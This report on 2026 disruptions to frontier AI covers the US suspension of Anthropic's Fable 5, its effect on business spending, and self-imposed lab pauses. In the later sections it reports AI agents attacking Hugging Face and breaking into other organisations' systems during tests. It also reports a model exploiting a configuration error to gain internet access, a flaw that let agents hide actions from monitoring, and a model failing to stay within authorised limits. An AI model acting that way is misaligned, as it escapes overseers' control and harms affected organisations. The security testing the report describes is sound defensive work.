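Spending records cover more ordinary customers, and they show no widespread move away from Anthropic. The share of American businesses paying the company rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4 per cent, according to Ramp, while OpenAI's share was flat. Anthropic's share reached 43.5 per cent in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and 43.8 per cent in August. Among the few businesses that used platforms offering open and Chinese models in June, 93 per cent also paid Anthropic. These figures count customers,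 so they would not show if a company kept its subscription but used it less.

Some customers did use Anthropic's AI less, or at least spent less than expected. Hammond (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the suspension, but had since rebounded. Annual revenue, projected from a single month, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Some of June's lost business may have gone to OpenAI, an American rival. Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July in AI spending among customers of the payments company Slash, according to Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026).

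The loss was probably small because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few companies had built anything on it, and those that had could go back to Anthropic's older models. Demand was modest even in the first month after it returned, when Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp attributes this to its high price. Suspending a model that customers had relied on for a year would do far more damage.

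The suspension may have hurt trust in the United States more than it hurt American sales. At a G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared Washington might "flip the switch", according to a newsletter by the law firm Cravath (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation, and recommend keeping open-weight models as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. By August, however, analysts and investors told Hammond that customers cared less about politics than about price and performance.

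An American safety statute would differ from this episode. The letter was an access restriction aimed at one company, with no published standard. The head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter (S&P Global, 2026). Rasser argues that the United States should replace such orders with a review agency created by law. Anthropic, which objected to the letter, also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

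Unlike most release delays, the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model they had built. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, raised this problem in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026). He thinks good domestic regulation takes time and will involve some mistakes, so a country needs a large lead before it can regulate well. He would get that lead by keeping advanced chips from China.

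### The laboratory pauses of 2026

Companies imposed the other interruptions of 2026 on themselves. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. This pause in training lasted two weeks in August. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

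After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic stopped outside tests of their hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It explained these measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but still released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

OpenAI's second pause went further. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days,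 counted from the day of the incident.

Security work continued during this pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. These fixes might help protect OpenAI's models from theft as well as contain them. Outside evaluators had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the patches.

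Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A law that allowed release only after a model passed a safety test could have had the same result. The report doesn't establish how much OpenAI's researchers could still use the model or learn from it, which would determine how much of its lead the company gave up.

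OpenAI's foreign and American rivals did not stop when it paused. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, the month of OpenAI's first pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both during the second pause. A pause at one company first benefits its domestic competitors, and the country's lead shrinks only if none of them is close behind. If a law stopped all American developers at once, no domestic competitor could keep advancing to preserve that lead.

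The estimates given earlier suggest that the American lead over China grew after the pauses, from a little over four months in July to six or seven later in the year. China's shortage of chips and the American measures against distillation could explain the increase, so it can't be attributed to the pauses.

Epoch AI's index could not have detected much harm either. Even if OpenAI's two pauses had stopped all American progress for 25 days, the loss would have been just under one point at the usual rate of 14 points a year. A single new release can move the frontier by more than that.
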